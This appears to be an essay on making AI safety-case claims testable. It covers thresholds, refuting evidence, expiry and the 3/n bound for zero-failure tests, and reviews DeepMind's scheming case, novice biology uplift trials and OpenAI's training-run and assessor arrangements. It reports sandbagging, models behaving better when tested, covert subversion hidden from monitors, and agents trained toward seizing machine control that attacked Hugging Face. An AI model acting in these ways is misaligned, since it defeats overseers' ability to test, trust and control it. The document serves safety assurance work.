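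Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties verify a safety case's evidence and assess whether its controls stay effective over time. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) goes further and proposes a licence for each deployment, with conditions and an expiry date, that the authority could revoke. The scheme is untested, and although it would suit a hospital, which has a reason to apply, someone planning an attack with a downloaded model would not apply.

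For the most capable models, the EU code of practice requires developers that sign it to report to the EU's AI Office why they consider the systemic risks acceptable. The report must describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and developers must update it if they have reason to think something has seriously undermined the justification.

This duty resembles the statement of restrictions that the Ariane inquiry wanted. But the AI Office receives the full report, while the companies that build on the model may not, even though they are often the only ones who know that their product breaks an assumption. A separate duty in the AI Act requires developers to tell these companies about a model's capabilities and limitations. Neither duty helps much once an assumption has failed for an open-weight model, because the developer can update its report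 but can't recall copies that have already been downloaded.

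## What a claim about a model needs before it can be tested

Assumptions of use limit where a claim about a model applies, but a tester also needs to know what result would disprove the claim. Lee and colleagues define a claim in a safety case as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. "Model M is safe" doesn't meet that definition because it omits most of what would make it true or false.

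The basic formula, P(H | M, C, T) ≤ t, includes the harm (H), the model (M), the context (C), the period (T) and the threshold (t). To make the claim well-posed, meaning specific enough for evidence to count for or against it, the developer also has to state what evidence would refute the claim and when the claim expires.

### Rewriting "model M is safe"

Suppose a company sells M as a coding agent. It first has to settle what "M" refers to, because developers often update a model without changing its name, and a better scaffold can make the same weights far more capable. In the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google DeepMind stated that Gemini 2.5 Pro "up to version 06-17" had not reached any of its Critical Capability Levels, the levels of ability it treats as dangerous without extra protection. The finding doesn't cover later versions. The company's claim might therefore begin "version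 3.1 of M, running in our standard coding scaffold".

Next, the company defines the harm as damage of more than $10 million to computer systems that its customers don't own. The claim no longer covers buggy code, leaked patient records or help with weapons, so those need separate claims.

The context has two parts, which can change independently. One is who uses the model and how they access it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain tasks, and notes that there are many degrees of deployment. The company's claim covers only businesses it has vetted that use M on its servers, so it does not cover a thief who copies the weights.

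The other part is the safeguards. If the company promised only that "a person approves risky actions", it could keep that promise with an employee who approves everything within a second. It therefore promises a measurable result, that its monitoring software will stop at least 99% of the actions M takes outside the scope of its task.

The period is six months. But M is more likely to cause a disaster in two million tasks than in two thousand, so the company also states the amount of use. Its threshold is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the harm happens even once across all customers.

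With a refuting result and an expiry date, the claim reads:

> Between 1 January and 30 June 2027, version 3.1 of M has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing more than $10 million of damage to systems our customers don't own, across up to two million coding tasks for vetted businesses. This applies only when M runs on our servers in our standard scaffold, and it assumes that our monitor stops at least 99% of out-of-scope actions. We will withdraw the claim if M acts out of scope in more than 1 in 2,000 test tasks, or if the monitor misses more than 1% of the violations we plant. The claim expires on 30 June 2027, or as soon as we change the weights, the scaffold or the monitor.

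People can still dispute every part of this claim. A regulator may think 1 in 1,000 is too high, or doubt that the vetting works. But they now know which part they disagree about, and a tester can start testing the claim.

### What a clean record shows

The company could have promised to withdraw its claim if M caused a $10 million disaster. Such a disaster would be strong evidence against the claim, but it would come too late. Six months without one would be very weak evidence for the claim, because that would still happen nine times out of ten if the true chance were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000. The company therefore needs to watch for something that happens more often, such as M acting out of scope.

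Even then, a perfect test result doesn't show that the rate is zero. If M acts out of scope in a fraction p of tasks, the chance that it gets through n independent tasks without doing so is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

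p ≈ 3/n

If a behavior never occurs in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n, or 10% after 30 trials, 1% after 300 and 0.1% after 3,000. A reported rate of zero therefore means little without the number of runs. AISI's rate of zero for supply-chain attacks by GPT-5.5 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 10% if it came from 30 runs, but only 0.3% if it came from 1,000.

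To show that M acts out of scope in at most 1 in 2,000 tasks, the company needs 6,000 test tasks with no out-of-scope action. At that rate, M would act out of scope about 1,000 times in two million tasks, and a monitor that stops 99% of these actions would miss about 10. If each missed action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 million disaster, the total risk is about 1 in 1,000, which just meets the threshold. With only 3,000 clean tasks, the company could only rule out rates above 0.1%, and the calculated risk would double to 2 in 1,000.

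Suppose M acts out of scope once in the 6,000 tasks. The upper bound then rises to about 4.7/n, or 0.08%, so the tests no longer support the claim. They don't refute it either, since one failure in 6,000 is well below the limit. The company would have to run more tests or make a weaker claim.

The calculation relies on the chance that a missed action becomes a disaster, which is much harder to measure than the other two factors and may be little more than a guess. But testing for the disaster directly would take about six billion clean tasks, so the company has to rely on this kind of argument.

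The bound also applies only to the version and scaffold that the company tested, on tasks like the ones in the test. If the 3,000 runs consist of 30 tasks repeated 100 times each, and M's behaviour depends mainly on the task, the company has learned about as much as it would from 30 runs, and the bound is nearer 10% than 0.1%. The bound also holds only if the test detects every out-of-scope action and M does not behave better because it recognises a test.

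If a company finds a failure, trains M to avoid it and repeats the same tests, the formula doesn't apply to the second set of results, because M may have learned to pass those tests without changing its behaviour on others.

Finally, the formula assumes that tasks arrive more or less at random, but attackers choose their prompts deliberately. If one prompt in a million gets past M's refusals, a test of 6,000 random prompts will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. To test for misuse, a tester has to search for the worst prompt, and the strength of the evidence depends on how hard the tester searched.

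### DeepMind's claim about scheming

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided the need for billions of tests by arguing that the model lacked the stealth or situational awareness it would need to cause severe harm by scheming. Testers can look for these abilities without waiting for harm to occur.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six outside reviewers examined the case, each spending about a day a week on it for three months. They found gaps in nearly every part of the claim:

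| Part of the claim | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Model and scaffold | Gemini 2.5 Pro, but unclear whether this included its scaffold, memory and tools |
| Harm | "Severe harm", with no stated scale |
| Users and access | "Internal deployment", without saying which teams or for what purposes |
| Safeguards | Human oversight, without saying what the overseers do |
| Period | The current model and its "immediate successors" within four months |
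| Threshold | "Could not" cause harm in the diagram, "almost certainly incapable" in the abstract |
| Refuting evidence | No account of what observed behaviour would invalidate the case |
| Expiry | No measurable conditions, such as a jump in test scores |

The reviewers couldn't judge whether Gemini might cause severe harm without knowing how much harm counted as severe. In a separate paper, DeepMind had defined severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers replied that, until society agrees on a threshold, the developer has to say what its own case covers.

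They therefore defined the term as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They drew on New York's RAISE Act and a scale from Britain's National Protective Security Authority. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher bar of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed sixty people would count under the New York law but not under the other two definitions.

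The choice of definition affects one of the reviewers' arguments. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers offered two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. But Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike is a counterexample under their definition, and neither is under OpenAI's.

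The CrowdStrike outage is still a serious problem for DeepMind's premise. The outage was an accident, whereas a scheming model would have to deliberately get a harmful change approved. But a model that could pass off sabotage as an ordinary mistake might need much less skill than DeepMind supposed.

The reviewers thought DeepMind's test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini didn't reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in real deployment. One reason for the weak rating was that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. The reviewers gave these ratings in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective.

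DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for about four months. The reviewers pointed out that the case relied on the model lacking planning and awareness of context, and that DeepMind's staff would spend those months improving both because customers want them. Four months may be a reasonable guess, but a claim like this should also expire if a new version does much better on the tests.

The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or published it as research. An undefined term is a smaller fault in research. The reviewers also praised DeepMind for making its reasoning more explicit than most developers do, which made the gaps easier to find.

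### A trial of novices in a laboratory

DeepMind's tests concerned what a model can do by itself. To find out whether a model helps people do something dangerous, researchers have to test people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, were given 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

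The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They made a virus that carried a fluorescent protein and isn't known to cause disease. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

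The preregistered main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, this comparison could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated afterwards that the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

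They therefore also pooled the results of all five tasks, in an analysis that they chose after seeing the data. It suggested that access to the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Whether this supports a claim that the models are safe depends on how the claim is worded:

| Claim about novices and mid-2025 models | Does the trial support it? |
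|---|---|
| Access at most triples the chance of success on a typical task | Yes, if one accepts the pooled analysis |
| Access at most doubles it | No, because the interval reaches 2.62 |
| Access makes no difference | No, because the analysis gives an 85.5% chance that it helps |
| Access adds little to the chance of completing a whole project | Not settled, because only nine people completed the central tasks |
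| Gemini 2.5 Pro adds little by itself | Not tested, because participants could use any of the models |

A small increase on each task can become a large one over a whole project. If a project requires success at three tasks, and a model multiplies the chance of success at each by 1.4, the chance of succeeding at all three becomes about 2.7 times as high. The trial found no sign of such an increase, but it was too small to rule one out.

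The trial was a demanding test in one respect, because the companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were switched off. But it was lenient in other ways. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices may not have been able to spot the errors. More skilled people might have got much more out of the same models.

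Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". Their trial did not include obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, and developers have since released more capable models. GPT-5 became available only on day 28 of the 39-day trial. A claim that cites these results should therefore specify that the trial took place in the summer of 2025, and it can't simply be extended to GPT-6 Astra.

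The choice of task matters as much as the date. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on answering questions and writing code on a computer, and reports a much larger effect than the laboratory trial did. Access to language models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and their odds of a correct answer about fourfold (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models made no clear difference on one of the tests, which asked for long answers about virology. Reporting only the computer tests or only the laboratory trial could give opposite impressions of the same kind of model, even if the results were reported accurately.

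### Evidence from before the final test

In their paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to draw on decisions made throughout development, rather than mainly on tests at deployment. One such decision is changing the training data to limit a model's knowledge of weapons.

Feakins and colleagues also object to how some safety cases connect claims to evidence. In one published template, the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument linking the two. But a model's failure at a hundred hacking exercises suggests low risk only if the exercises resemble real attacks and the testers did their best to make it succeed, and both conditions need supporting arguments. Without such arguments, they warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that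 confirms what its authors had already decided.

Their strongest point is that AI researchers recommend safety cases because safety cases have worked in industries such as nuclear power. If developers use the name without the methods, that success is no reason to expect the same from AI.

A careful process can't replace tests of the finished model. A model's capabilities become known only after training, so a developer could make every decision carefully and still produce a model with an ability nobody expected.

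Evidence from the training process is more useful for testing claims about a model's propensities. Weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company's records showed that training had rewarded an agent for taking control of its machine. Anyone who claimed then that the model would stay within its limits should have withdrawn the claim on seeing those records, whatever the final tests showed. So events in training, as well as test results, can refute a claim.

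### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed documentation for reinforcement learning runs. Unlike the documents that Feakins and colleagues criticise, it has to be ready while the model is still changing.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups the technical guidelines under alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under these guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, and should stop a run if the model recognises tests too often. They should also use their own models to attack the sandboxes, fix the weaknesses they find, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity.

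According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese technology news report, under OpenAI's proposed principles several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case, partly through their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

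A well-posed claim about a training run has to cover every version of the model that the run produces, because the weights change throughout. The rest of the context is easier to specify than after release, because the developer controls the sandbox, the tools and the monitoring. The automatic pause resembles an expiry condition, since the run can't continue on the old assurance once a serious alert goes unanswered.

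Most of these guidelines, though, are descriptions of good practice rather than claims about risk. A developer could follow them all and still not know whether the chance of another escape was one in ten or one in a thousand. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wasn't sure the proposal would be enough, but thought it would be a large improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full.

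The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning. Feakins and colleagues criticise separate safety cases for separate stages, because decisions at one stage affect the others. Developers could connect the cases as engineers connect components, so that what they establish about training becomes an assumption of the case for release, and somebody checks that it still holds. OpenAI's guidelines take a small step towards this by asking developers to track where they use a model's outputs, for example to train or grade other models, so that they can undo the effects if the model turns out to be misaligned.

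By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases of its own and signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months testing four claims, as quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The claims concern subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer:

- training gave models no incentive for subversion;
- strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion don't produce it;
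- models haven't attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are much easier to test than "our models are safe". A single record of attempted subversion would refute the claim about internal use. But if Apollo finds no such record, that is weak evidence unless the claim about detection is true, because a subversive model that hid its reasoning might leave no obvious trace. The claim about tests, like any clean result, is limited by the tests that were run, so it needs to state how many there were and how much they varied. Apollo has agreed to publish its methods and limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

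Unless outsiders can measure whether a model has passed a capability limit, they can't show that its developer is wrong. OpenAI later proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards before a model passes such a limit. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

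### Whether it is still a claim about the model

A critic might say that rewriting the claim this way concedes the argument, because the claim now describes a whole deployment and M is one part of it. Most of the four sentences in the claim about version 3.1 of M concern customers, servers and monitoring. If the company changes its monitor, the claim no longer applies, even though the weights are the same. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note that safety depends on outcomes as well as a model's outputs, because the same output can lead to harm in one environment and not in another.

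The opposite answer is that safety is a property of the model. If the company keeps the same customers, servers and monitor but replaces M with a model that acts out of scope ten times as often, the claim becomes false. Only the model has changed, so the difference between the two models must explain the difference in safety. People likewise treat a drug's safety at its labelled dose as a fact about the drug.

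Both answers are partly right, and how much weight each deserves depends on where the safety comes from. In the calculation for M, the risk was the product of how often M acts out of scope, how often the monitor fails to stop it, and how often a missed action ends in disaster. If M acted out of scope so rarely that the company met its threshold without the monitor, "M is safe for this harm" would be a fair summary. But the monitor reduces the risk a hundredfold, so the claim is largely about the company's operations.

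The type of argument behind a safety claim also affects what a developer may do next. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case noticed that its text presented an argument from inability, that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause harm, while its discussion of human oversight suggested an argument from control, that people would stop the model if it tried. If Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks those abilities, Google can give it to another team without a new argument, provided that the team's tools don't supply them. If Google is relying on oversight, it has to check how well each new team supervises the model.
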